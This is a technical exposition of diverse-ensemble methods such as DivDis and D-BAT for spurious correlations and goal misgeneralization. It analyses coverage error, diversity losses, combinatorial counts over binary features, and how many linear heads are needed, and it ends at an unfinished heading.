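# Whether a finite diverse ensemble contains the intended hypothesis

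## What it means for an ensemble to contain the intended hypothesis

The training data of a machine-learning system often fit more than one rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with a classifier for cows and camels. All the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based only on the background both label every photograph correctly. The two rules give different answers for a cow in the desert, but the training set has no such photograph. In real chest X-ray data, many images of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

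The same ambiguity affects the goals of trained agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two substantially different goals make the same behaviour optimal throughout training, a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and it differs from incompetence because the agent remains capable.

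If developers can train in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, they can reward the right behaviour directly. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) requires access to such situations and a reliable reward signal in them. Other proposals, developed mostly for classifiers, require only a sample of unlabelled new inputs and, usually, a few labels later. Developers train a group of predictors, called an ensemble, that all fit the training data but disagree on the new inputs, and then pick the one they intended. This can work only if the ensemble contains the intended predictor or one close to it.

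### Terms

The *source distribution* is where the labelled training data come from, here cows on grass and camels on sand. The *target distribution* is the distribution of inputs on which people will use the predictor, which may include cows on sand and camels on grass. The *unlabelled pool* is a finite sample of target inputs without labels. The *intended hypothesis* is the rule from inputs to labels that the designers want on the target distribution, here "name the animal". A *proxy* is a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the designers mean, such as the background. A *conflict case* is a target input, such as a cow on sand, for which features that predicted the same label throughout training predict different labels.

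A *consistent predictor* has zero or near-zero error on the source distribution. A *head* is one member of the ensemble, either an output layer on a shared network or a separate model. A *pure head* depends on only one feature, which may be the wrong one, so the background classifier is as pure as the animal classifier. A *mixed head* depends on several features. For example, a head that outputs "cow" only when the image shows both a cow and grass is mixed, but it is also consistent because it makes no mistakes on the training photographs.

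### The set of predictors that fit

Lee and colleagues (their method goes by the short name DivDis) give two definitions that make the ambiguity precise. Let F be the class of predictors that the learning method can express, and let L(f) be the average loss of a predictor f on the source distribution. The *ε-optimal set* is

F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

For small ε, this is the set of consistent predictors. Any two members make nearly identical predictions on source inputs, so more photographs of cows on grass, including held-out ones, give no reason to prefer one over the other.

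The intended hypothesis belongs to F(ε) only if the network can express it and it has low error on the source data. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) assume both conditions in *Agree to Disagree* when they posit a function that is optimal on both the source and target distributions. The assumption fails if systematic labelling errors in the training set contradict what the designers want, because the predictors consistent with those labels then exclude the intended hypothesis.

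For a neural network, F(ε) is typically infinite, since a tiny change to one weight gives a new function. Lee and colleagues' second definition uses the unlabelled pool to reduce it to a finite set. Two members of F(ε) are equivalent if they give the same label to every input in the pool, and the reduced set contains one element for each group of equivalent predictors. With n inputs and two possible labels, there are at most 2ⁿ groups. Twenty photographs give at most 1,048,576 groups, and usually fewer, because the predictors in F that fit the source data can't produce every pattern of labels on the pool.

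This reduction can separate only hypotheses that disagree somewhere on the pool. If the pool contains no cow on sand and no camel on grass, the animal classifier and the background classifier fall into the same group, and no procedure that compares predictions on the pool can tell them apart. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) therefore expect such methods to fall to chance accuracy as the proxy comes to match the true label on the whole pool.

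In a restricted class of predictors, one can list every predictor that performs well. *REALITrees* (2026) does this for decision trees, enumerating all the trees with near-optimal performance (a Rashomon set) instead of sampling a committee of them. If the intended rule is a tree in that class and fits the data well enough, the set must contain it. Nobody can make such a list for a large neural network, so ensembles of networks rely on a small number of heads, and whether one of them learns the intended rule depends on luck or design.

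### Coverage error

The *coverage error* of an ensemble is the rate at which its best head disagrees with the intended hypothesis on the target distribution. Write g for the intended hypothesis and f₁, f₂ and so on for the heads. Then

coverage error = minᵢ P( fᵢ(x) ≠ g(x) ),

where x is a random target input and the minimum runs over the heads. Coverage is *exact* when this number is zero, meaning that the ensemble contains the intended hypothesis, at least up to inputs that never occur. It is *approximate* when the number stays below some tolerance that the designers accept, say 5%.

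Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the target inputs. The background classifier is wrong on both kinds of conflict case, so it disagrees with the intended hypothesis on half the inputs. The mixed head that requires a cow and grass is wrong only on cows in the desert, which are a quarter of the inputs. An ensemble of these two heads therefore has a coverage error of 25%. If conflict cases instead make up 5% of the target inputs, split evenly between the two kinds, the same ensemble has a coverage error of 2.5%. This is within a 5% tolerance, although the best head still mislabels every cow in the desert.

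For this reason, Lee and colleagues report both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and proxy that the classifier handles worst. The Waterbirds benchmark consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On a version where the background matches the label in every training image, ordinary training reached 60.5% average accuracy on the target data but only 7.0% in the worst group.

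Matching the intended hypothesis on the pool is also a weaker condition than matching it on the target distribution. A head that disagrees with it on 1% of target inputs has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of agreeing with it on every input in a randomly drawn pool of 100.

### Two objectives that push heads apart

Heads obtained by training the same network from different random starting points explore F(ε) poorly, because every run has the same *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some consistent predictors rather than others. Language models that write code show a similar pattern. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models received programming tasks whose descriptions left the desired behaviour open. Each task was sampled ten times, and the resulting programs all behaved alike on between 50.3% and 73.0% of tasks, depending on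 the model and benchmark.

A *diversity objective* is a training loss that rewards heads for predicting differently from one another. The DivDis loss is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, computed on the labelled source data to keep every head consistent with it. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pool, and R is an optional regularizer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. All heads are output layers on one shared network and train at the same time.

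Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine an observer who sees the label that head A gives to a pool image and has to guess the label from head B. If the two heads always agree, the observer can guess perfectly. If they always give opposite labels, the observer can guess just as perfectly, by inverting what A gives. If B outputs "cow" on half of the images that A labels "cow" and on half of those that A labels "camel", then A's label is no help at all. The formula is

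MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. Here p(a, b) is the share of the pool on which A predicts a and B predicts b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head taken alone. The product p(a) p(b) is what the joint share would be if the two predictions were statistically independent. The sum therefore measures the distance of the actual joint shares from independence, and it is zero exactly when the predictions are independent. (This way of comparing two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

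Suppose two heads each label half the pool "cow" and the other half "camel", and they agree on 75% of it. Both output "cow" on 37.5% of the pool and both output "camel" on 37.5%, which leaves 12.5% for each of the two ways they can disagree. Every product p(a) p(b) is 25%, so the mutual information is 0.75 log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits, against a maximum of 1 bit.

The regularizer R penalizes a head whose predictions collapse into one label. Without this penalty, a head could reach zero mutual information with every other head by outputting "camel" for the whole pool, because a constant carries no information. A flexible network can do this and still fit the source data. R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label shares a head predicts on the pool and shares the developers choose in advance, often those of the source data. Removing R lowered worst-group accuracy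 on the perfectly correlated Waterbirds task from 82.4% to 77.5%, but made almost no difference on one comparable task with photographs of faces.

Pagliardini and colleagues use a more direct loss in their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). They train the first model in the ordinary way. The second model then minimizes

CE(f₂) + α Σ A(f₁, f₂), with A = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ].

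The sum runs over the pool, p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to label 0 on a given input, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The bracketed expression is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its label at random from its predicted probabilities. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 (with natural logarithms). If one instead gives "cow" 0.1, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty drops to 0.20. A third model would incur this penalty with each of the first two.

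D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. The target labels are unknown, but if some consistent predictor gets them right, the first model's target error cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any consistent predictor. The second model approximates the predictor that disagrees most with the first. Training in sequence also keeps the simplest rule in the ensemble, because the first model learns it. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both models at once on a toy problem, they got two more complicated rules and lost the simplest one. The weight α needs careful tuning, and they used values from 1 down to one millionth, with smaller values for larger networks, which can more easily disagree on the pool without using a new feature.

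The table below compares the two losses for two heads that each label half the pool "cow". Mutual information is for definite labels, and the D-BAT penalty is the average per input when each head gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9.

| Share of the pool on which the heads agree | Mutual information (bits) | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.96 |
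| 25% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

DivDis rewards heads for agreeing half the time, as unrelated features would, while D-BAT rewards them for never agreeing. Lee and colleagues reject plain disagreement because a head and its exact opposite disagree everywhere while using the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues answer that on a pool of only conflict cases, two heads that use different features are also exact opposites, so mutual information treats the most useful pair as if it had no diversity. Each point is correct for a different kind of pool. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the animal head and the background head agree on half the pool and minimize mutual information. If the pool holds only conflict cases, the same two heads minimize the D-BAT penalty. The *mix rate*, the share of target inputs that are conflict cases, therefore affects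 which loss suits a problem. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that heads disagree selectively instead. Neither the DivDis nor the D-BAT formula includes the intended hypothesis, and disagreement alone cannot ensure that any head comes close to it.

### Coverage and selection

Training a diverse ensemble determines *coverage*, which is whether the ensemble contains a good head. *Selection* is the separate task of finding that head. Benoit and colleagues consider training the critical stage because a selection rule can only return a head that exists. In their experiments, they assume an oracle that always picks the best head, so any remaining error is coverage error.

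Lee and colleagues describe three ways to select a head. Developers can label a random sample of the pool and keep the head with the highest accuracy on it. They can also rank the pool inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ and label only those at the top. This requires fewer labels because labelling an input on which all heads agree doesn't help developers choose between them. Or they can use the source data alone to inspect which region of an image each head relies on. In a task where each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, labelling one input chosen by disagreement was enough to find the better of two heads, while random labelling worked with 32 labels.

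Good selection does not make up for poor coverage. On the perfectly correlated Waterbirds task, Lee and colleagues applied their selection step to two independently trained networks and got 36.0% worst-group accuracy. The same step applied to two DivDis heads gave 82.4%. Selection can also fail when the right answer is covered. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that generates several readings of a fact, retrieves candidate entries from a taxonomy for each, and merges them into one list. Merging lost 7.4 points in cases where the right entry was among the candidates but dropped out of the final list. In a pilot from the same paper, prompting for diverse readings reduced their overlap but also lowered their joint coverage, because each reading retrieved worse results on its own. The pilot was small and used a language-model task, but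 it shows that more distinct hypotheses can cover less.

For selection by random labels, Lee and colleagues prove a bound. Let N be the number of heads and Δ the gap in target error between the best head and the second best. To pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to label

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

independent random target inputs, where log is the natural logarithm. The proof has two steps. If the measured error of every head lies within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also comes out best in the measurement. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, puts the chance that a given head misses this margin at no more than 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). Adding up over N heads gives at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2), and setting that equal to δ and solving for m yields the formula.

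With a gap of 0.3 and a permitted failure probability of 0.05, two heads require 98 labels, 1,000 heads require 236, and a million heads require 389. Because the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads, it is tempting to train many heads and choose among them afterwards.

The gap Δ has a far larger effect on the number of labels needed. If Δ shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03, two heads require 9,738 labels, a hundred times as many. A large ensemble may well contain near-copies of its best head, in which case Δ is close to zero and the required sample is enormous. This does less practical harm than it seems to, because choosing the worse of two heads whose error rates differ by three percentage points adds only those three points of error.

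The formula includes the gap between heads but not the error of the best one. An ensemble whose two heads have target errors of 0% and 30% therefore requires the same 98 labels as one whose heads have errors of 45% and 75%. The guarantee holds for both, but developers get the intended hypothesis only from the first ensemble, since the best head in the second is barely better than a coin toss.

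## Binary features that are perfectly correlated in training

When every input is a short string of bits, one can list all the consistent predictors and check by hand which ensembles contain the intended one. Suppose each input has K binary features, and every feature equals the label throughout training. The source data then contain only two distinct inputs, the all-0 string with label 0 and the all-1 string with label 1. The intended hypothesis outputs one of the K features, and the other K − 1 are proxies.

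The photographs of cows and camels fit this description with K = 2. Let A be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let B be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The input 11 is a cow on grass, and 00 is a camel on sand. The conflict cases are 10, a cow on sand, and 01, a camel on grass.

### How many predictors fit the data

A predictor gives an answer, 0 or 1, for each of the 2^K possible inputs. Training settles two of these answers and leaves the other 2^K − 2 open, so the number of consistent predictors is

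2^(2^K − 2).

The number of predictors consistent with the training data is 4 for two features, 64 for three, 16,384 for four and more than a billion for five. With K features, only K of these predictors are pure, so pure predictors make up half of the total with two features, about 5% with three and 0.02% with four.

The count assumes that the learner can express every rule on K bits. Benoit and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for large neural networks, so every labelling of the unseen inputs remains possible. They warn that covering that space of labellings might take exponentially many heads.

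With two features, the whole list fits in a table.

| Head | 00 | 11 | 10 (cow on sand) | 01 (camel on grass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A-and-B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-or-B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A-and-B is the mixed head described earlier, and A-or-B outputs "cow" when the image shows either a cow or grass.

### Two pairs that disagree equally often

The four heads in this table form six pairs. Four of these pairs, such as {A, A-and-B}, disagree on one conflict case. The other two, {A, B} and {A-and-B, A-or-B}, disagree on both.

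An objective that only rewards disagreement, such as the D-BAT penalty, therefore gives {A, B} and {A-and-B, A-or-B} the same score, however common each input is. But {A, B} contains the intended hypothesis whichever feature the designers meant, while in the other pair each head is wrong on one of the two conflict cases, so the coverage error is 25%.

Mutual information does separate the two pairs when the four inputs are equally common. A and B are then independent, as in the earlier example, and their mutual information is 0. For the mixed pair, the shares are as follows:

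- Both heads output 1 on the input 11, a share of 1/4. Independence would give 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.
- Both output 0 on the input 00, again a share of 1/4 where independence would give 3/16.
- On the two conflict cases A-and-B outputs 0 and A-or-B outputs 1, a share of 1/2. Independence would give 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

The mutual information is therefore

¼ ln(4/3) + ¼ ln(4/3) + ½ ln(8/9) ≈ 0.085 nats,

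or about 0.12 bits. (A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms.) The dependence arises because A-or-B always outputs 1 when A-and-B does. A pair made of one pure head and one mixed head scores worse still, at 0.216 nats.

The regularizer R in the DivDis loss widens the gap between {A, B} and the mixed pair. A-and-B outputs 1 on 25% of the inputs and A-or-B on 75%. If the developers set the expected share at 50%, R penalizes each of these heads by a further 0.131 nats and does not penalize A or B. So for two features in equal proportions, {A, B} is the only pair with zero diversity loss, although the mutual information term alone can favour the mixed pair when conflict cases are much more common.

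### The D-BAT theorem and its first model

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in this two-feature setting, a second model that minimizes the D-BAT loss outputs B and ignores A. They assume that the training data are half 00 and half 11, with the label equal to both features, and that the first model always assigns probability 1 to the label that equals A. They also assume that the pool is half 10 and half 01, the two conflict cases. The theorem's wording describes the pool as uniform over every combination of features and label that never occurs in training, but the proof uses only these two inputs.

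The proof is short. On the input 10, the first model is certain of label 1, so the probability that the two models disagree is just the probability that the second model gives to label 0. On 01, it is the probability that the second model gives to label 1. Writing p₂ for the second model's probabilities, the average penalty is

½ [ −log p₂(0 | 10) − log p₂(1 | 01) ].

Each term reaches its minimum of zero when the probability inside it is 1, so the second model must output 0 on 10 and 1 on 01. To fit the training data, it must also output 0 on 00 and 1 on 11. B is the rule that gives these four answers. Pagliardini and colleagues stress that the argument relies on a pool that contains inputs with only one of the two features.

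The theorem relies just as much on the assumption that the first model is pure. Suppose the first model has learned A-and-B instead. It outputs 0 on both conflict cases, and the same steps give a penalty of ½ [ −log p₂(1 | 10) − log p₂(1 | 01) ], which is lowest when the second model is A-or-B. In this setting D-BAT reverses the first model's answers on the conflict cases, which turns a pure head into the other pure head and a mixed head into the other mixed head. The theorem therefore shows that D-BAT preserves purity, not that it produces it.

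Pagliardini and colleagues make this assumption because networks trained by gradient descent often show *simplicity bias*, meaning that they rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones that predict the label equally well. Two of their datasets allow a rough check. Each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture, which shows a coat or a dress in one dataset and a car or a truck in the other. The digit and picture always match in training, but in testing the label follows the picture and the digit is random. A head that uses only the digit should therefore score 50%, and one that uses only the picture should score 100%. A-and-B and A-or-B should each score 75%.

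Ordinary training scored 52.9% with clothes and 50.0% with vehicles, which is what a pure digit head would get. The better of the two D-BAT models scored 94.8% with clothes and 73.3% with vehicles. Neither mixed head could score 94.8% with clothes. The vehicle score is harder to interpret because it could come from either a mixed head or a picture head that often confuses cars with trucks.

In those datasets the digit is much easier to learn than the picture. Daniels and colleagues argue that D-BAT works poorly when neither feature is clearly easier. Ordinary training then tends to place the decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples, and this boundary passes through the conflict cases. In the two-bit setting, for example, if the inputs are points in a plane, the line farthest from both 00 and 11 is A + B = 1, which passes through 10 and 01. Tilting this line slightly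 gives A alone or B alone, and shifting it slightly gives A-and-B or A-or-B.

Daniels and colleagues also trained on the original Waterbirds data, where a few training images show birds on the "wrong" background. When both D-BAT models learned from bird labels, accuracy on birds averaged 60.2%, with a wide spread between runs. When one model learned from background labels instead, accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%. They attribute this to the model trained on background labels learning a cleaner version of the background feature, which gave the other model something more useful to disagree with. DivDis, which trains its heads together, barely changed (91.0% and 91.7%). Developers who do not know the proxy would not have background labels.

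### Why the theorem stops at two features

Add a third feature, C, which is 1 for a cloudy sky and 0 for a clear one, and suppose every cow in the training set stood under a cloudy sky and every camel under a clear one. There are now six unseen inputs: 110, 101, 100, 011, 010 and 001. Let the pool contain all six equally often, and let the first D-BAT model be A, as the theorem requires.

The second model again reverses the first on every unseen input. It outputs 1 on 111, 011, 010 and 001, so it matches neither B nor C. It outputs A if all three features agree and the opposite of A if they don't. With two features the same rule produces B, but with three it produces a mixed head. If the designers intended B and all eight inputs are equally common, this head is wrong on 110 and 001, or 25% of inputs, while A is wrong on 50%.

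The recipe amounts to checking whether an input resembles the training data and changing the answer if it does not. Pagliardini and colleagues list this kind of shortcut as a limitation of their method.

Adding a third D-BAT model doesn't fix the ensemble. The first two models already give opposite answers on every unseen input, so a third must agree with one of them. If it gives label 1 a probability of p, its combined penalty is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the loss pushes the third model towards a probability of 0.5 on every unseen input.

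### Independent heads as permutations

Mutual information works better for three features, at least in principle. If all eight inputs are equally common, A, B and C are independent and each is 1 on half the inputs. The ensemble {A, B, C} then has zero diversity loss, the minimum. Daniels and colleagues call a loss *proper* if the correct hypotheses attain its minimum, and they show that the DivDis loss is proper when the features have zero mutual information on the target distribution. A proper loss can still have other minimizers.

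Suppose K heads fit the training data and all 2^K inputs are equally common. Suppose also that each head is *balanced*, meaning that it outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs, and that the heads are mutually independent.

1. For each input, write down the outputs of all K heads in order. This gives a string of K bits, which serves as a codeword for the input.
2. Because the heads are balanced and mutually independent, every possible codeword has a share of 1/2^K. There are 2^K equally common inputs, so each codeword belongs to exactly one input.
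3. Because every head fits the training data, the all-0 input has the all-0 codeword and the all-1 input has the all-1 codeword.
4. The remaining 2^K − 2 inputs share out the remaining 2^K − 2 codewords, one each. Every way of doing this is a permutation of the unseen inputs, and there are (2^K − 2)! of them. In the other direction, every permutation defines K heads that are balanced, independent and consistent.
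5. The order of the heads doesn't matter, so each ensemble appears K! times in this count. The number of different ensembles is (2^K − 2)! / K!.

For two features, the number of ensembles is 2!/2! = 1, which is the pair {A, B}. For three features it is 6!/3! = 120, and for four it is 14!/4! = 3,632,428,800. All of these ensembles have zero diversity loss, but in each case only one consists entirely of pure heads.

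An ensemble need not be entirely pure to be useful, since developers only need the one feature they intended. The share of ensembles that contain it follows from a symmetry. A balanced, consistent head outputs 1 on the all-1 input and on 2^(K−1) − 1 of the 2^K − 2 unseen inputs. The number of such heads is therefore the binomial coefficient C(2^K − 2, 2^(K−1) − 1), which is 2, 20 and 3,432 for two, three and four features. Rearranging the unseen inputs turns any of these heads into any other, and it turns each ensemble in the count into another one. Every balanced head therefore belongs to the same number of ensembles. Each ensemble holds K heads, so the share that contains a given one is

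K / C(2^K − 2, 2^(K−1) − 1).

| Features (K) | Consistent predictors | Balanced consistent predictors | Ensembles of K independent heads with zero loss | Share that contains a given feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 64 | 20 | 120 | 15% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 3,432 | 3,632,428,800 | 0.12% |

With five features the share falls to about one in 31 million.

The DivDis loss of Lee and colleagues sums the mutual information of each pair of heads, so it requires only pairwise independence, which is weaker than mutual independence. This affects the last row, but it makes no difference for three features. Three balanced, pairwise independent heads must produce every codeword once, only codewords with an even number of 1s, or only codewords with an odd number of 1s. The training data force both 000 and 111 to occur, which rules out the last two options.

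For four features, pairwise independence allows extra ensembles, so 3,632,428,800 is a lower bound. One example consists of A, B, C and a head that outputs 1 when an odd number of A, B and C are 1. Every pair of heads is independent, and every head fits the training data. If the designers intended the fourth feature, D, each of the four heads is wrong on half the inputs.

With three features, the misses are usually smaller. Suppose the designers intended A, which outputs 1 on three of the unseen inputs. Those three inputs can receive any three of the six available codewords, which gives 20 possibilities. The best head is the one whose position has the most 1s across the three codewords. Of the 120 ensembles, 18 contain A, 96 have a coverage error of 25%, and 6 have a coverage error of 50%.

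### Three mixed heads worked in full

One ensemble with zero loss contains no pure head at all. Besides 111, its heads output 1 on these inputs:

- H₁ on 110, 101 and 011
- H₂ on 110, 100 and 010
- H₃ on 101, 100 and 001

The table gives their outputs in full.

| Input (A B C) | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
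| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows show that all three heads fit the training data. Each column has four 1s, so the heads are balanced. All eight combinations of outputs occur exactly once, so the heads are mutually independent and the diversity loss is zero. The ensemble is the pure set with the codewords of 100 and 011 swapped.

That single swap makes H₁ differ from A, H₂ from B, and H₃ from C, in each case only on inputs 100 and 011. The error rates against each possible intention are as follows.

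| Head | Error if A was intended | Error if B was intended | Error if C was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| H₂ | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| H₃ | 25% | 75% | 25% |

The coverage error is 25% whichever feature the designers had in mind, and the mistakes are systematic. If the designers wanted to classify by animal, H₁ mislabels every cow on sand under a clear sky and every camel on grass under cloud. Any procedure that selects a single head will have an error of at least 25%, although a majority vote of the three heads happens to reproduce A exactly.

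Training more heads helps very little if the loss must stay at zero. Two balanced, independent heads agree on four of the eight inputs. Two of those are 000 and 111, so the heads agree on only two of the six unseen inputs. Five heads form ten pairs, which allows 20 agreements in total on the unseen inputs. But when five heads each output 0 or 1 on an input, at least four pairs agree, which makes at least 24 agreements over the six inputs, so five heads cannot reach zero loss.

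Only one fourth head can be added to H₁, H₂ and H₃, and it outputs 1 on 111, 011, 010 and 001. It is wrong on 75% of inputs if A was intended and on 25% if B or C was, so the coverage error stays at 25%. Among all four-head ensembles with zero loss, 20% (4 in 20) contain a given feature, compared with 15% for three heads.

### What a bias towards simple rules has to deliver

Training doesn't pick at random among the ensembles with zero loss, so these percentages aren't success rates. A learner with a bias towards simple rules should be more likely to find {A, B, C}, whose heads each depend on one feature, than an ensemble in which every head depends on three. Pagliardini and colleagues rely on such a bias when they describe D-BAT as a search among the few simplest hypotheses instead of only the simplest. Since all 120 ensembles have the same diversity loss, even a weak bias could determine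 which one training finds.

There is some evidence that this happens. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on a classification task with three input dimensions and measured how strongly each head's predictions correlated with each dimension. The heads came to depend on different dimensions. In the worked example, H₁ would have a correlation of 0.5 with each of the three features, so this measurement would distinguish it from a pure head. Benoit and colleagues likewise find that heads trained with D-BAT and DivDis stay aligned with the learner's inductive bias, though the diversity term could have destroyed that alignment.

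The bias has a good deal to do, however, because the diversity loss is the same for every permutation of the unseen inputs. This remains true at other mix rates as long as the six unseen inputs are equally common among themselves, and it applies to any loss that uses only the heads' outputs. To see how much is left to the bias with three features, imagine choosing the heads one at a time while keeping the loss at zero. There are 20 candidates for the first head, of which 3 are pure. If it is A, there are 9 candidates for the next, and only B and C are pure. If that one is B, 4 candidates remain and only C is pure. The bias must make the right choice each time. (The counts agree with the earlier total, since 20 × 9 × 4 / 3! = 120.)

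The last of these choices favours the argument from simplicity. All four remaining candidates depend on C, so a learner cannot avoid a difficult feature by mixing A and B, and C is the only candidate that does not also depend on A or B. The argument is weaker when there are fewer heads than features. With two heads, the usual number in these experiments, a learner that prefers simple rules learns the two easiest features, and the intended one may be the third.

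Learning H₁ first also excludes every pure head from a zero-loss ensemble, because H₁ agrees with each of A, B and C on 75% of inputs and so has 0.19 bits of mutual information with each. H₁ is the majority vote of the three features. If the inputs are corners of a cube, its boundary is the plane farthest from both training inputs, A + B + C = 1.5. A learner biased toward wide margins would therefore choose H₁ first, although one biased toward rules with few features would reject it. In Lee and colleagues' three-dimensional task, independently trained models relied on all three dimensions about equally, as a majority vote does.

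## Linear classifiers

An unrestricted head can change its output on one unseen input without changing any others. With three binary features, this freedom allowed 120 ensembles with zero diversity loss. A linear classifier is more constrained because it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is positive, so changing one weight affects its output on many inputs. Under certain conditions, this constraint leaves the pure heads as the only ensemble with zero diversity loss.

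### Two features and a quarter circle

The simplest experiment by Lee and colleagues uses points in a square with coordinates from −1 to 1. The training points with label 0 fill the upper left quadrant, and those with label 1 fill the lower right. The target points fill all four quadrants, with label 0 in the left half and label 1 in the right half. The intended hypothesis therefore uses horizontal position, and vertical position is a proxy.

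Let A be the horizontal coordinate and B the vertical coordinate with its sign reversed. In training, A and B are both positive for label 1 and both negative for label 0. The conflict cases are the points in the upper right and lower left quadrants, where A and B have opposite signs.

A linear classifier through the origin outputs 1 when aA + bB is positive. Doubling both weights changes no output, so only the direction of (a, b) matters, and each classifier corresponds to a point on a circle. If b is negative, the classifier mislabels training points with label 1 where B is large and A is small, which exist because the training data fill their quadrants right up to the edges. The same is true for a, with A and B swapped. If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, the classifier makes no mistakes in training. The classifiers consistent with the training data therefore form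 a 90-degree arc. The pure A classifier is at one end, the pure B classifier is at the other, and the classifier that weights both equally is in the middle. Its boundary is a diagonal of the square.

Lines that miss the origin add nothing to this set, because both classes have training points arbitrarily close to the origin and any such line puts some of them on the wrong side.

When Lee and colleagues trained a network with two heads on this task, both heads first learned much the same rule as ordinary training. For about 100 steps, the classification loss fell while the mutual information between the heads rose. The heads then diverged until one used horizontal position and the other used vertical position. The horizontal head scored much higher on the target points than an ordinarily trained model. The diagonal boundary would score 75% on these points. In a harder version, they added noise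 to the horizontal coordinate of the training data, so the intended boundary no longer fitted perfectly and was harder to learn than the proxy. DivDis still found both boundaries.

Lee and colleagues also trained 20 linear classifier heads, which spread out over the whole set of consistent linear classifiers, including the diagonal. They conclude that DivDis can cover the near-optimal set with enough heads, and for linear classifiers one can calculate how many are enough.

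### From angles to error rates

Suppose the target distribution is rotationally symmetric, meaning that inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin. Two classifiers whose weight vectors form an angle of θ degrees disagree on the inputs between their boundaries. These inputs fill two opposite wedges of θ degrees each, out of a full circle of 360, so the rate of disagreement is

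2θ / 360 = θ / 180.

The formula also holds for more than two features, because projecting every input onto the plane that contains the two weight vectors doesn't change either classifier's output, and the projected directions are still uniform. The square in Lee and colleagues' task is not rotationally symmetric, but a head's error against either pure classifier differs from the formula's value by at most 2.3 percentage points.

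A head therefore has an error of at most ε against every classifier within 180ε degrees on either side, which is a stretch of 360ε degrees. Covering an arc of 90 degrees takes

90 / (360ε) = 1 / (4ε)

evenly spaced heads, rounded up. For a tolerance of 5%, each head covers 18 degrees, and five heads at 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81 degrees are enough. For 1%, the number is 25. If 20 heads were evenly spaced from one end of the arc to the other, no consistent linear rule would be more than 2.4 degrees from the nearest head, so the coverage error would be at most 1.3% whichever rule the designers intended. Two heads at the ends cover A and B exactly but miss the diagonal rule by 25%.

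The mutual information loss favors spreading the heads out in this way. For two heads at an angle of θ degrees, the loss is 1 − h(θ/180) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It falls from 1 bit at 0 degrees to zero at 90 degrees, and it falls fastest near 0 degrees. If 10 of the 20 heads sat at each end of the arc, the 90 pairs of identical heads would contribute 1 bit each, for a total loss of 90 bits. Spacing the heads evenly lowers the total to about 73 bits.

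Covering every weighted mix soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With d features, the consistent classifiers are the part of a sphere in d dimensions where no weight is negative, which is 1/2^d of its surface. Each head covers a round patch with an angular radius of α = 180ε degrees. With three features and a tolerance of 5%, the patch is 0.62% of the sphere and the consistent part is 12.5%, so at least 21 heads are necessary. Each further feature halves the consistent part but shrinks the patch by a factor of roughly sin α, which is 0.16 for α = 9 degrees. Comparing the two areas shows that the number of heads is at least

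(1 / (2 sin α))^(d − 1).

For a 5% tolerance, this is about 3.2^(d − 1), or more than 34,000 heads for ten features. The true minimum is higher because round patches overlap and extend past the edges.

### What independent training finds

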